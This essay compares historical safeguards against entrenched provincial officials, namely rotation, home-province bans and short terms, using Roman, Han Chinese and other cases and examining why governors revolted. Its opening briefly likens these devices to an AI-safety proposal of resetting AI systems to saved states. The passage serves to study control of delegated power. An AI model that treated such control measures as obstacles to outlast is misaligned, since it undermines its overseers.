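# Rotation, home-area bans and short terms for officials as safeguards against local power bases

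## How delegated office becomes a local power base, and three devices against it

Governments use rotation, short terms and bans on serving in one's home area to keep distant officials dependent on the capital. The Roman Republic, imperial China and the Ottoman Empire each used some mixture of these rules, and many modern civil services still do. Similarly, people who work on AI safety have proposed resetting an AI system periodically to an earlier saved state, so that it loses whatever it has picked up since.

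The rules address a problem that comes with governing a large territory. A ruler who cannot be everywhere must let others collect taxes, command soldiers and judge disputes in his name, and an official who does all this in one province for long enough may stop needing the ruler. In an essay on viceroys in *The Dynastic Centre and the Provinces*, edited by Duindam and Dabringhaus (2014), the historian Jürgen Osterhammel describes the head of a distant province as a servant who could be recalled instantly but was usually also the true master of his territory. Osterhammel notes that the centre, meaning the ruler or government that appoints and can recall such officials, nearly always chose appointees over royal relatives, because a prince of the blood is much harder to remove than a functionary with no secure claim to his post.

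### Why one man held the soldiers, the taxes and the courts

Until the 1830s a letter from England took five months at best to reach India, so a governor who asked London for instructions could expect to wait most of a year for the answer. In Han China (206 BCE–220 CE), months could pass before the court heard of a famine, a rebellion or an invasion at the frontier (Brown and Xie 2015, *Between heaven and earth*). Nobody could run a province by letter at that speed, so the official on the spot needed authority to act first and report afterwards. According to a Chinese proverb, a commander in the field may decide even against the king's orders.

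Delay explains why the centre delegated so much, and partly explains why it gave so much to the same person. A commander needs revenue close at hand to feed his soldiers. Tax collection provokes resistance and lawsuits, so the collector needs soldiers and a court. If separate officials hold these powers, each can block the others, and the only person who can settle their quarrel is months away. A Han governor was therefore responsible for all civil and military business in his commandery, the largest unit of administration, and also administered criminal and civil law. Other empires gave their governors less power, and some withheld command of the troops or the right to impose new taxes.

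The Han court had only thirteen inspectors, each with a staff of nine, to watch more than a hundred commanderies. Brown and Xie describe this using the social scientist Herbert Simon's phrase "the problem of control": the leaders of a large organisation have no time to find out what is going on in it, so they hand power to others, who may use it for themselves. Sng (2014) argues in *Size and dynastic decline* that the problem worsens as territory grows. Officials whom the ruler cannot monitor extort money from taxpayers, so the ruler has to keep taxes low to prevent revolts.

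### How an official entrenches himself

A local power base consists of the followers, revenue, troops and information that an official holds in one place and could use against the centre. Entrenchment is the process by which he acquires one and becomes hard to remove. Its steps can happen in any order, and most look like ordinary administration at the time.

No governor can run a province alone, so he fills the posts below him with men who owe him their living. In *The Religion of China* (English translation 1951), the German sociologist Max Weber describes the Chinese official arriving in a new province with a large following of kinsmen, friends and clients. If the centre recalls such an official, his followers stand to lose their places too, so they have a reason to help him stay.

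An official who marries into a leading local family and buys land ties himself to people who were there before he came. He protects them while in office and gains allies who have tenants and standing of their own. His children grow up with an inheritance in the province and no particular interest in the capital. This is one way delegated power in monarchies tended, as Osterhammel puts it, to turn dynastic.

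He also keeps some of the money he collects. In the Chinese system Weber describes, an official owed his superiors a set sum, paid most of his administrative costs out of what he collected and kept the surplus, so the central government did not know how much a province yielded. Swaveda's *Arthashastra* (1915), an English translation of an old Sanskrit treatise on statecraft attributed to the royal adviser Kautilya, illustrates the difficulty of detecting theft by comparing officials who handle revenue to fish: nobody can tell whether a fish under water is drinking.

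An official can use the revenue he retains to pay soldiers. If they receive their wages and promotions from him year after year and never see the ruler, they come to depend on him. He may then be able to refuse an order of recall.

The governor's remaining step is to become the centre's only source of information. A capital learns about a province largely from the man who governs it. When he reports a bad harvest, his superiors cannot easily tell a real shortfall from a theft, and when he reports a threat on the border, they cannot tell whether he needs the extra regiments. Weber mentions local administrations that falsified their land registers. Other officials had little incentive to correct false reports. Brown and Xie cite a second-century investigator who told a governor that a poor evaluation of a magistrate could bring scrutiny of the governor's own administration.

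An official can build a local power base without bad intentions. One who knows which families matter, what the land yields and which officers the soldiers trust will govern better than a stranger, and he would need the same knowledge to defy the capital. Li (2019) argues for rotation on the ground that a politician with a long tenure gains formidable power from knowing local conditions very well. Cui Shi, a Han scholar and official who died in 170 CE, argued for long tenure instead. He complained that rapid rotation discouraged administrators from serving the people under them well, and he proposed leaving them in place for several decades so that they could take root. Both writers assume that officials become more competent and more dangerous as they get to know a place.

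### Rotation, avoidance and the short term

Rotation means moving officials from post to post, on a schedule or whenever the centre chooses. The *Arthashastra* recommends it as a remedy for embezzlement, advising the king to confiscate what his servants have stolen and transfer them from one job to another so that they cannot steal more.

The rule of avoidance bars an official from serving in his home area, and often from places where he has relatives or property. According to Brown and Xie, the Chinese government used the rule because it feared that officials would collude with local interests, and because it wanted men who could carry out harsh policies, which is difficult among one's own neighbours. Some governments followed a similar principle by custom. Osterhammel counts thirty-three governors-general of India from Lord Cornwallis in the 1780s onwards, only two of whom had risen through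 the colonial administration.

A short term limits how long the rules allow an official to hold one post. Tenure, the time an official actually serves, can be much longer because rulers extend and renew terms. For example, an official whose one-year term is renewed nine times serves ten years in the province.

Governments often combined these devices, but each can exist without the others. With only a short term, an official may serve once in his home town and retire there. With only rotation, he may move every three years among the districts of his native province. With only a home-area ban, a stranger may hold a governorship for life. The devices also act at different stages of an official's entrenchment.

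| Step | Rotation | Rule of avoidance | Short term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing followers | Parts him from followers who stay behind, but not from those who travel with him | Denies him a ready-made circle of kin and old friends; does not stop him recruiting a new one | Leaves him less time to fill posts |
| Marrying and buying land locally | Makes local ties less useful, since he will leave | Excludes the ties he was born with; later ones only if the ban extends to them | Weakens the motive, unless he expects renewal |
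| Keeping revenue | A successor may discover the gap | Little effect, beyond removing relatives who could hide the money | Caps the total, but may hasten the taking |
| Winning the troops' loyalty | Breaks the bond if the troops stay put | Keeps him from commanding men of his own district | Shortens the time they serve together |
| Controlling information | A successor gives the centre a second account | Removes a motive to shade reports for neighbours, along with the knowledge to check them | A successor gives a second account, if the centre does not renew the term |

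Rotation interrupts the most steps by which an office becomes a power base, but only if everyone else stays in place. A general who takes his regiments to the next province keeps the most dangerous part of his power base. A home-area ban applies at appointment and does little to limit the power an official builds up afterwards, so it needs to be combined with rotation or a fixed term. The drawback of a short term is that an official who expects to be gone in a year has every reason to take what he can now.

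All three devices leave in place the local clerks, deputies and notables who stay when the appointed official moves on. Brown and Xie estimate that perhaps as many as 96 percent of Han officials were natives of the area in which they served, because the home-area ban applied only to the small group with commissions from the capital. In the commandery of Yingchuan, several years could pass before the central authorities discovered that the governor had become senile and a lowly clerk had taken charge. Weber thought this pattern was general in China. The newcomer usually did not understand the dialect or know the customary law, so he relied on native advisers and assistants, who came to hold the actual power. Osterhammel calls the newly arrived viceroy a prisoner of his clerks. The power that the governor failed to acquire often stayed in the province, although the local staff seldom had the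 rank or the soldiers to lead a revolt, and the centre may have found them easier to live with than a strong governor.

### Four tests of success

If the devices worked, four kinds of event should have become rarer.

The clearest evidence of a local power base is a revolt led by a sitting official. Peasant risings and mutinies count only if such an official led them. Even this evidence must be interpreted carefully, because an order to move can itself set off the revolt. An official who means to keep his province has to act before his successor arrives.

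Offices can also become hereditary without any fighting. A son succeeds his father, the centre confirms him, and after a generation or two nobody at court expects to choose the successor. In 1841 the Ottoman sultan made Mehmed Ali's governorship of Egypt hereditary, though the province remained Ottoman in name.

Withheld revenue is probably the earliest sign of entrenchment and the hardest to measure, because the officials who withheld it also kept the accounts. A small remittance is weak evidence by itself, since the province may have owed little. Sng shows that the Chinese state taxed lightly between 1700 and 1850, especially in regions far from Beijing, and attributes this to the ruler's own caution.

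Provinces that broke away are the easiest cases to find in the historical record, but a province may also break away because of a foreign invasion or popular uprising that no personnel rule could have prevented.

### Why a quiet province proves little

Rulers who rotated their governors usually took other precautions too, so if no governor revolts for two centuries, rotation may or may not be the reason. They divided commands. In Qing China (1644–1911), a governor-general and a governor sometimes lived in the same city with overlapping duties, which led to quarrels but also let the court play them against each other. Rulers held families hostage, as the Tokugawa shoguns of Japan did with the wives and heirs of regional lords. They kept central armies under their own command, so that a provincial rebel could expect to lose however devoted his followers were. A single chapter of the *Arthashastra*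 prescribes transfers along with several temporary heads for each department, daily examination of their work, and spies.

Weber's account shows how hard it is to separate the effects of different controls. He credits the home-province ban and transfers every three years with keeping Chinese officials from becoming independent like feudal vassals. A page later he credits the examinations, which made education rather than birth the qualification for office. Both may have mattered, and counting revolts cannot show how much each contributed. The Han dynasty offers a partial comparison because it had home-area bans and short terms but no regular examination system, though it differed from later dynasties in many other ways. Officials may also have obeyed for reasons largely unrelated to these rules. Jeroen Duindam, introducing the volume on dynastic centres, finds material interests and shared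 ideals alongside coercion in most durable political arrangements. A governor who hopes for promotion at court, or who believes in the dynasty's right to rule, is unlikely to rebel whether or not he is transferred.

Rotation can be a result of central control as well as a cause of it, because a governor has to obey the order to move. A strong centre can rotate everybody and would have faced few revolts anyway, while a weak one leaves its most powerful officials in place for fear of provoking them. The *Arthashastra* gives similar advice: seize wasteful men who lack backing, leave alone those with a strong party behind them, and grant permanent posts to loyal officers who increase the revenue. The treatise does not record what any king did. But if a ruler followed it, the officials who stayed would include both the most loyal and the most dangerous, so comparing them with those who moved would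 not be a fair test of rotation.

Changes in the rules are better evidence than long periods of calm. If a government suspends rotation while its armies and other controls stay the same, and governors then begin to pass their posts to their sons, the case for rotation is fairly strong. But if governors were already withholding revenue before the centre stopped moving them, the end of rotation was more likely a symptom of the centre's weakness than its cause, and a decree restoring the old schedule would have changed little.

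## Rome from one-year governors to the ban on home provinces

Rome changed its rules for governors repeatedly over some eight centuries, and ancient writers often recorded why. The oldest rule, the one-year term, began as a limit on elected magistrates and originally had nothing to do with provinces. Under the Republic, which by tradition began in 509 BC, citizens elected two consuls each year to head the government and command the army. They later added praetors, who ranked just below the consuls. Both offices carried *imperium*, the authority to command soldiers and judge disputes. Annual elections kept any one man from becoming a king. They also made magistrates answerable, because in practice nobody could bring a magistrate to trial until his year in office ended.

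A war could outlast a commander's one-year term. In 327 BC the consul Quintus Publilius Philo was besieging Naples as his year was running out. The Romans did not want to change commanders in the middle of a siege, so they let him continue in 326 "in place of a consul" (*pro consule*). This extension, called prorogation, let a man keep his army after his term of office ended.

Prorogation began as an emergency measure and became routine because Rome ran short of magistrates. By the time it annexed Asia (western Turkey) in 129 BC, it had seven permanent provinces and only six praetors a year, according to Drogula (2011), in *The Lex Porcia and the Development of Legal Restraints on Roman Governors*. Two of the six normally stayed in the city to run the courts, and there were usually wars to fight elsewhere. The Senate, the council of former magistrates that assigned commands, therefore had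 to leave some governors in place for a second or third year, although the legal term was still one year.

### Laws for men out of reach

Early commanders had very few rules to follow. In one ancient tradition that Drogula cites, the consuls of 223 BC left a dispatch from the Senate unopened until they had fought their battle, because they knew it ordered them to lay down their commands. The Senate did get regular reports, but the commanders themselves wrote them. Barrandon (2020) infers from surviving official letters that commanders sent these reports at the end of each consular year, in time for decisions about troops and provinces.

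Legal limits came later and first targeted extortion. A law of 149 BC created a permanent court where provincials could recover what a governor had extorted, and a later law doubled the penalties. Around 100 BC the *lex Porcia* forbade a governor to lead an army out of his province, or to travel outside it, without the Senate's permission or a reason of state. It also made him responsible for his staff. Drogula argues that these rules mostly affected praetors, who held fixed territories, while consuls were usually assigned a war, which could move. He counts at least eight praetors prosecuted for extortion between 149 and 100 BC, four of them in the five years before the *lex Porcia*.

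The dictator Sulla added two more rules in 81 BC. A governor had to leave within thirty days of his successor's arrival, and one who took his army out of the province or started a war without authority committed treason. Sulla himself had marched his army on Rome in 88 BC. Older histories also say he made consuls and praetors stay in the city for their year of office and go abroad only afterwards. Girardet's *Die Lex Iulia de Provinciis* rejects this, citing magistrates who left for their provinces before their year was up.

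Nobody in the province could enforce any of these laws, so they worked only if the governor came home and gave up his command. They could deter a man who wanted a career in Rome, but not one prepared to return with his legions.

### Verres and Cicero

Gaius Verres governed Sicily from 73 to 71 BC and is notorious largely because Cicero, then a rising advocate, prosecuted him for extortion. Cicero put Verres's thefts at forty million sesterces. He told the court that Verres had planned to keep the first year's profits for himself, give the second year's to his patrons and defenders, and use the third year's, the largest, to bribe the jury. Cicero concluded that provincials would soon ask Rome to abolish the extortion court, because without it a governor would need to steal only enough for himself.

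Verres's governorship of Sicily is weak evidence against one-year terms, though it is often cited as such. He served three years because his successor never arrived, and by Cicero's account he took most in the third. A strict one-year limit would have spared Sicily the second and third years. The case does show what a governor could do when he expected to hold a rich province only once and then face a court he could bribe. Our main evidence is the prosecution speeches of Cicero, who wanted a conviction.

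In 52 BC Pompey, Rome's leading general, carried a law aimed at candidates who borrowed heavily to win elections and counted on repaying their lenders from a province soon afterwards. The law put five years between an office in Rome and a command abroad, so the lenders would have to wait. It also reduced the supply of governors. According to Craig's *Cicero's Proconsulship in Cilicia 51-50 B.C*, this shortage forced Cicero, who had happily given up a province after his consulship of 63, to take one in 51. Girardet argues instead that the law bound only former praetors, and that Cicero had to go because the consuls of 51 preferred to stay in Rome during a political crisis. Either way, the new system soon broke down. Tribunes, officials who could veto public business, blocked the Senate's next appointments, and during 50 BC deputies and junior officials ran the provinces that should have gone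 to former praetors.

Cicero governed Cilicia, in southern Turkey, for exactly a year, from 31 July 51 to 30 July 50. An express letter from Rome took forty-seven days to reach him. He spent the late summer and autumn on campaign, ending with a siege of fifty-seven days, and heard cases from February. Even so, he capped interest at 12 percent and, as Craig recounts, got the inhabitants to pay their current taxes and five years' arrears. He also examined the local Greek magistrates, and reports that they confessed to thefts reaching back ten years, which several earlier governors had not stopped, and repaid the money.

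Cicero could not make his changes as governor last, because the next governor could revoke his orders just as he had revoked those of his predecessor, Appius Claudius. In *Letters to Atticus* (Cicero, 1919), an English edition of his letters to his closest friend, he writes that Appius took offence, and compares him to a doctor who is angry that a second doctor has changed the prescription.

The treatment of Salamis, a town in Cyprus, changed with the governor. Scaptius, an agent of the senator Brutus, was demanding 48 percent interest from the town. Under the governor Appius, he had commanded cavalry and used it to shut the town's council in its chamber until five members starved to death. Appius's successor, Cicero, removed the cavalry and recognised only 12 percent. But when the townspeople asked to deposit the money in a temple, which would have stopped the interest, Cicero persuaded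 them not to press the point. In a letter about the case, he wondered what would become of them if Brutus's brother-in-law were the next governor.

Cicero was also desperate to leave. He wrote to almost everyone he knew in Rome to make sure that nobody extended his term. When the year ended, the Senate had not named a successor, and Cicero handed the province to Coelius, a relatively inexperienced financial officer who had arrived that month. Cicero's brother Quintus was there and had governed Asia for three years, but Cicero feared that people would accuse him of keeping the province in the family. Craig concludes that Cicero never grasped the importance of his work. He governed Cilicia conscientiously for twelve months, but the province got limited value from him because he regarded the post as an interruption of his real career.

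### How exceptions undid the one-year rule

The Republic's most dangerous commanders held their armies under special laws. In 67 BC Pompey received a three-year command against the pirates of the Mediterranean, finished it within months and moved straight on to a war in the east. In 55 BC the tribune Gaius Trebonius passed a law giving the two consuls five-year commands, Crassus in Syria and Pompey in both Spanish provinces. Cassius Dio, a senator who wrote in the early third century AD, reports in *Roman History, 39.33* that they could raise as many soldiers as they wished and make war or peace with anyone. Much of what we know about Roman governors comes from Dio.

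Pompey stayed just outside Rome and governed Spain through legates, deputies who commanded in his name. In 52 BC, the year of his law on the five-year gap, he had his own command extended by another five years. Cassius Dio thought he should have been ashamed, but Girardet argues that the gap did not apply to consuls, so Pompey broke no law.

Julius Caesar had received his own five-year command in 59 BC, covering northern Italy, the coast across the Adriatic and southern Gaul. He received a second five-year grant in 55 and used the time to conquer the rest of Gaul. He began with four legions of about five thousand men each and ended with about ten legions. Plunder made him rich enough to pay some of the legions himself and to lend money to politicians in Rome. His soldiers had followed him for most of a decade and expected him to find them land when they retired. Much of what Rome knew about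 the war came from Caesar's own accounts.

Historians have argued since the nineteenth century about when Caesar's command legally ended. Girardet puts it on 31 December 50 BC. Others prefer a date earlier that year, and some think the law set no exact day. The date mattered because Caesar's enemies intended to prosecute him as soon as he became a private citizen. He wanted to go directly from his command to a second consulship, and they wanted a gap between the two. In January 49 the Senate ordered him to dismiss his army. This attempt to end his command prompted him to revolt and lead the army into Italy, and by then he had the means to win.

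In 46 BC Caesar, then dictator, limited former praetors to one year in a province and former consuls to two, and forbade anyone to hold a command for longer. Cassius Dio (*Roman History* 43.25) writes that Caesar did this because his own many years in Gaul had increased both his forces and his desire for power. Dio wrote more than two centuries later and may have been guessing at the motive, although the guess is reasonable. Within three months of Caesar's murder in March 44 BC, the consul Mark Antony had overridden the limit by passing a measure that gave him a five-year command in Gaul.

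Long tenure made Caesar stronger, but a Roman general could turn on the city without it. Sulla marched on Rome in 88 BC after a rival had taken command of a lucrative eastern war from him, and his soldiers followed because they wanted the plunder from that war. He was still in his one-year term as consul, so a limit on tenure would not have stopped them.

### One year where it was safe

In 27 BC Augustus, Caesar's heir and the first emperor, became governor of nearly every province that had an army. Cassius Dio says that Augustus gave the weaker provinces back to the Senate on the grounds that they were peaceful and kept the stronger ones, "alleging that they were insecure". His command was formally for ten years, but he kept renewing it until he died four decades later.

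Augustus could not be in all these provinces at once, so he used legates, as Pompey had done in Spain. Proconsuls governed the quiet provinces, and Augustus restored the five-year gap between their office in Rome and their posting. They drew lots for their provinces, though Cassius Dio adds that emperors later chose which names went into the draw. Legates governed the armed provinces. They wore military uniform and a sword and, according to Cassius Dio, served beyond a year for as long as the emperor pleased. Livius' *Governor (Roman)*, a modern overview, gives the usual tenure as twelve months for a proconsul and thirty-six for a legate.

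The emperors kept the strict one-year term mainly for governors with few soldiers. These governors, called proconsuls, gave them little trouble, but this is weak evidence for short terms, because a proconsul without a legion lacked the troops to rebel. The exception was Africa (roughly modern Tunisia), where the proconsul had a substantial army. When a man whom Caligula (emperor 37–41 AD) distrusted drew the province by lot, the one-year limit did not reassure the emperor. According to Cassius Dio, Caligula transferred the governor's soldiers to a separate official, an arrangement that still held in Dio's day.

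### How long should a governor stay?

Cassius Dio sets out his own view in a speech that he gives to Maecenas, an adviser of Augustus, and dates to 29 BC. Historians generally read the speech as a programme for Dio's own time. In it, Maecenas recommends that governors receive salaries and serve at least three years, unless they misbehave, and at most five (*Roman History*, 52.23). He argues that posts of a year or so "merely teach the officials their bare duties and then dismiss them" before they can use what they have learned, while very long ones fill many men with conceit and encourage them to rebel.

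Maecenas also objects to giving a man one important post straight after another. He says it makes no difference whether someone governs a single province for too long or several in succession. This amounts to an argument against relying on rotation, because a transfer removes the danger that comes from local friends and money but not the danger that comes from getting used to command. The remedy for the latter is a period at home as an ordinary citizen, which Maecenas thinks improves governors in any case.

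The emperor Tiberius (14–37 AD) preferred to leave governors in their posts. In his twenty-two years he sent only two to Judaea, Valerius Gratus and Pontius Pilate. The Jewish historian Josephus reports in *The Antiquities of the Jews, 18.143–18.239* that Tiberius thought all governors take what they can, and those who expect to leave soon take it faster. To illustrate this, Tiberius told of a wounded man who begged a bystander not to drive the flies from his sores, because these flies were already full and a fresh, hungry swarm would kill him.

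Suppose, as in the parable, that each new governor takes a fortune *F* soon after he arrives, and a smaller sum *m* in every year he serves. Over *N* years, with governors who stay *T* years each, the province loses *NF/T + Nm*. Longer tenure reduces the first part but not the second. Over Tiberius's reign, Judaea would have lost twenty-two fortunes to one-year governors, compared with two under the two governors he sent.

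Tiberius's argument for long terms holds only if governors take less once they have enriched themselves. Verres, if Cicero was right, took more in his third year than in his first. The figure *F* may also grow with tenure, as a governor learns where the province's money is. Josephus seems not to have been fully convinced that Tiberius acted out of kindness, since he tells the story as one example of the emperor's habit of putting things off, alongside his slowness in receiving ambassadors and hearing prisoners' cases.

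The parable is about what taxpayers suffer, but Tiberius's long appointments also put his own safety at risk. Lentulus Gaetulicus commanded the army of Upper Germany, on the Rhine, for about ten years from 29 AD and was popular with his troops. The Roman historian Tacitus records a persistent rumour that he wrote to Tiberius offering a kind of treaty, in which he would stay loyal and keep his province, and would regard the arrival of a successor as a death sentence. Tiberius left him alone, and Caligula later had him executed for conspiracy in 39. The letter may be an invention, but Tacitus's readers evidently found it believable that an emperor could no longer safely recall a governor who had served ten years.

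A new governor's inexperience could also encourage revolt. Under Augustus, the Cantabri of northern Spain joined a revolt partly because their governor, Gaius Furnius, had only just arrived and they assumed he knew nothing about them. Cassius Dio adds that Furnius defeated them anyway.

### What the rebels had in common

The governors who tried to seize the empire in the major revolts of the first two centuries AD do not appear to have been in post much longer than their colleagues, which suggests that long tenure was not the main danger. Some of the dates are approximate because historians have to reconstruct them from inscriptions and passing remarks.

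| Rebel and year | Province | Time in post | Legions in the province | Home province? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vindex, 68 | Central Gaul | Unknown, probably short | None | No, but his family came from neighbouring Aquitania |
| Galba, 68 | Northern and eastern Spain | About eight years | One | No |
| Vitellius, 69 | Lower Germany | About a month | Four | No |
| Vespasian, 69 | Judaea | About two and a half years | Three | No |
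| Saturninus, 89 | Upper Germany | Uncertain, probably a year or two | Four | Not known to be |
| Avidius Cassius, 175 | Syria | About nine years | Three, with authority over neighbouring provinces | Yes |
| Septimius Severus, 193 | Upper Pannonia, on the Danube | About two years | Three | No |
| Pescennius Niger, 193 | Syria | About two years | Three | No |
| Clodius Albinus, 193 | Britain | One or two years | Three | No |

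Only Galba and Avidius Cassius had served much longer than the usual three years. If legates served three years on average and revolts were randomly timed, the typical rebel would have been in post for about a year and a half, close to what most of these men had served. Nine cases are too few to be conclusive, and emperors probably gave the longest appointments to men they trusted. Still, a rule recalling every governor after three years would have removed two of the nine before they revolted.

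Vitellius is the clearest case, because he had no time to build a following before his troops hailed him as emperor. Galba, who had taken the throne in the summer of 68, is said to have given him command of Lower Germany because he thought a man who cared only about food was no threat. Vitellius reached the Rhine around the beginning of December. The legions of Germany already had grievances against Galba. He had rewarded the communities that supported Vindex, whose rising the legions had crushed, and had recalled Verginius Rufus, the popular commander of Upper Germany, who had turned down his men's offer of the throne. On 1 January 69 the legions of Upper Germany would not swear loyalty to Galba, and the next day the troops at Cologne, in Lower Germany, hailed Vitellius as emperor.

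The army was in effect the permanent local staff of these provinces. A soldier served for about twenty-five years, often in one camp, and might see eight governors if each served three years. Moving the governor broke his ties with the troops, as the emperors intended, but the troops kept their ties with each other and could make use of whichever senator was in command.

The number of legions a governor commanded seems to have mattered more than how long he served. In 193, after two emperors had been murdered three months apart, three governors made bids for power, although Albinus at first accepted the title of junior partner to Severus. They governed Upper Pannonia, Syria and Britain, the only provinces with three legions each. The timing of revolts suggests that the succession mattered too. Those of 68–69 and 193 broke out when an emperor was losing control or had just died, and Avidius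 Cassius rebelled after a false report that Marcus Aurelius was dead.

The successful rebels, Galba, Vitellius, Vespasian and Severus, all used a province to take the whole empire, and none wanted just a province for himself. Roman governors could hope to become emperor, which was worth much more than ruling an independent Syria or Spain. Their revolts are therefore limited evidence about officials who only hoped to keep what they held.

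### Avidius Cassius and the ban on home provinces

Avidius Cassius came from Cyrrhus in northern Syria, the son of an orator who became governor of Egypt. He made his name in a war against Parthia, Rome's rival in Iran and Iraq, and Marcus Aurelius appointed him governor of Syria in about 166. Marcus then spent years fighting on the Danube and put Cassius in "charge of all Asia" (Dio, translated by Cary, in *Übersetzung Die Markomannenkriege unter Mark Aurel*). In the spring of 175 Cassius declared himself emperor. Syria and Egypt recognised him, but the governor of Cappadocia, the next large military province to the north, stayed loyal to Marcus. Cassius's own soldiers killed him after about three months.

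Marcus responded with a law that no one should govern the province he came from. Dio says this was because Cassius had rebelled while governing Syria, which contained his home. China's Han dynasty already had its own home-area ban.

Cassius's birthplace was only one of several things that made him dangerous. He had been in Syria three times as long as the average legate, he had authority over several provinces at once, and he believed the throne was empty. The law dealt only with birthplace and left length of term and size of command to the emperor's discretion. Home ties probably helped Cassius, since Syrians and Egyptians came over to him quickly. But Pescennius Niger, who was not a Syrian, led the next revolt there eighteen years later. He had been in the province for about two years when he declared himself emperor in Antioch, its capital, with strong local support. The ban can therefore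 have done little to prevent revolts in Syria.

An earlier case gives the ban somewhat more support. On 1 July 69, the prefect of Egypt, Tiberius Julius Alexander, a native of Alexandria, became the first to have troops swear loyalty to Vespasian. Egypt supplied much of Rome's grain, and Vespasian's cause would have been weaker without the province. But the prefect was backing another man's bid, and he contributed mainly two legions and the grain supply.

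Roman lawyers extended the principle to ties that an official might form after he arrived. The *Digest*, a collection of older legal opinions that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, contains early third-century rulings that barred an official from marrying a woman from the province where he served or buying land there. These rules closed off the two most common ways for a stranger to become a local. One jurist also decided that if the government divided a province, a man born in one half could serve as a legal adviser in the other, because it no longer counted as his own.

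A late fourth-century law preserved in Justinian's *Code* treated it as sacrilege to seek office in one's home province, unless the emperor granted the post of his own accord. Emperors could therefore still appoint local men when they found it useful. In 554, after reconquering Italy, Justinian dropped the ban there and had bishops and leading residents choose governors from among the people of each province. Twenty years of war had ruined Italy, and he seems to have thought that men who knew it would do less harm than strangers who had paid for their posts.

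### Smaller provinces and separate commands

Severus had won the throne from a three-legion province, and he made it harder for others to do the same. He split Syria in two soon after defeating Niger. He or his son Caracalla split Britain as well, and Caracalla moved a boundary on the Danube so that Upper Pannonia lost a legion. After that, no governor had more than two legions. In the Maecenas speech, which he sets in 29 BC, Cassius Dio advises against trusting one commander with more than two legions, a limit that matches the practice of Dio's own lifetime.

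Emperors had used the idea before on a smaller scale. In 89, Saturninus started a revolt against the emperor Domitian at Mainz, where two legions shared a camp. He may have paid for it with the soldiers' savings, which were held in the camp. Domitian afterwards banned double camps and capped how much soldiers could deposit. As far as anyone knows, he did not shorten his governors' terms.

Smaller commands did not bring peace. Between 235 and 284 more than twenty men held the title of emperor, most of them raised by soldiers, and many more tried to claim it. Foreign invasions forced the government to gather troops from several provinces under one general, recreating large commands. Diocletian (284–305) roughly doubled the number of provinces, to about a hundred, and began to take soldiers away from governors altogether, giving them to separate commanders whose districts often covered several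 provinces. Constantine, who ruled until 337, largely completed this separation.

After that, civil governors almost never rebelled. Usurpers in the fourth century were mostly generals, court officials or relatives of the ruling family. Separating civil and military command had moved the danger to the officers who still had troops, though a general now depended on other officials for his soldiers' food and pay. The separation also caused problems in the frontier provinces, where a governor facing bandits or a raid had to ask for help from a commander who did not answer to him.

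In the 580s or soon afterwards the emperor Maurice reversed the policy in Italy and North Africa, placing each under an exarch who held both civil and military authority. Both regions were under attack and too far from Constantinople to wait for instructions. In 608 Heraclius, the exarch of Africa, rebelled, stopped the grain ships to the capital and sent an army into Egypt. Two years later his son sailed to Constantinople and took the throne.

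## Home bans, frontier commands and rotated armies in China from the Han to the Song

By about 175 AD, when the revolt of Avidius Cassius led Rome to keep governors out of their home provinces, Han China had had a similar ban for nearly three hundred years. At about that time Cai Yong, a scholar and court official who often wrote to the emperor about policy, complained that the Han ban had gone too far. He said that posts in two northern provinces had stood empty for months because the rules left almost nobody eligible.

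### Outside governors and native staff

The ban seems to have become regular practice under Emperor Wu (141–87 BC). A governor could not come from the commandery he ran, and a county magistrate could not come from the commandery that contained his county. No decree survives, so historians infer the rule mainly from officials' recorded birthplaces. For the offices of the later Han (25–220 AD), they rely heavily on one treatise by the third-century historian Sima Biao, according to *The Administrative Structure of Later Han*, a modern reference guide.

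Emperor Wu broke the home-area ban when it suited him. He sent Zhu Maichen to govern his native Kuaiji, on the south-east coast, because Zhu had a plan for attacking a troublesome neighbouring kingdom.

A governor chose most of his own staff, and by custom he chose natives. The most powerful of them, the officer of merit, handled appointments and so decided who else worked in the office. In the 160s a rhyme circulated that the real governor of Runan was its officer of merit, Fan Pang, and that the appointed governor only signed the papers. In a companion verse, the governor of neighbouring Nanyang sat whistling while a local man did his job.

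A governor from outside soon acquired dependants. Each year he recommended men for office at court, in the later Han roughly one for every 200,000 people in his commandery. Those men and his former staff owed him loyalty for life, and some mourned him as they would a father. When the court transferred him, his hold on the old commandery weakened, but he kept followers there and gained more in the next. The Yuan family had supplied ministers of the highest rank for four generations by the 180s, and Yuan Shao, one of its younger members, could call on former staff and protégés across much of the empire.

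### The three-way exclusion

The home ban also had a loophole, because a man from province A could supervise province B while a man from B supervised A. Each had the other's relatives in his power, so each had a reason to be lenient. The court barred such exchanges, and barred families linked by marriage from supervising one another. Later it added the three-way exclusion (*sanhu fa*). Historians disagree about the details, but on one reading, if a man from A governed B and a man from B governed C, nobody from C could govern A.

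Officials did observe these rules. When the court named Shi Bi governor of Shanyang, he reported that his wife's family came from there, and the court sent him to Pingyuan instead.

Every appointment made other candidates ineligible elsewhere. The vacant posts were in You and Ji, which covered much of modern Hebei and the country around Beijing. These provinces supplied the empire with armour and horses and had just been through several years of raids and famine. Cai Yong wrote that the exclusion ruled out men from eleven of the thirteen provinces, and that candidates from the other two also faced length-of-service requirements. He thought the ban added little, since officials already had the law to fear, and he cited Zhu Maichen as a native whom an earlier emperor had been right to send home to govern. He asked Emperor Ling to set the exclusion aside for able men, but the emperor did nothing.

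Cai Yong was arguing a case and may have exaggerated. But the dynasty's official history also reports, in its own narrative, that the two provinces went without appointments for a long time.

### Governors with armies, 188

The thirteen provincial inspectors ranked well below the governors they watched, with a salary grade of 600 bushels of grain compared with 2,000. An inspector therefore had little standing of his own and much to gain from exposing a superior, and he did not normally command an army. After the Yellow Turbans, a huge religious uprising, broke out in 184, the court needed someone who could direct several commanderies at once. In 188 an imperial kinsman, Liu Yan, proposed replacing the inspectors of troubled provinces with senior ministers who would have full authority over troops and civil officials. The court agreed and sent three, including Liu Yan.

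Liu Yan, an outsider from the middle Yangtze, took over Yi, the province around modern Sichuan. He recruited an army from refugees who were also outsiders, and killed more than ten of the leading local men. An ally cut the road to the capital, and Liu Yan reported that bandits had blocked it. When he died in 194, his son succeeded him and kept the province for another twenty years. Of the other two appointees, Liu Yu, in the north-east, refused the throne when Yuan Shao and others offered it to him, and Huang Wan soon returned to the capital.

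Being a provincial governor was therefore not enough to make a man a warlord, and some men became warlords without holding that office. In 188 and 189 the court twice told Dong Zhuo, a general who had long fought in his native north-west, to hand his soldiers to another commander. He answered that he had led troops for ten years and his men were attached to him because he had fed them. He kept them, marched into the capital later in 189 and deposed the emperor, after which nobody at court could recall anyone from his post.

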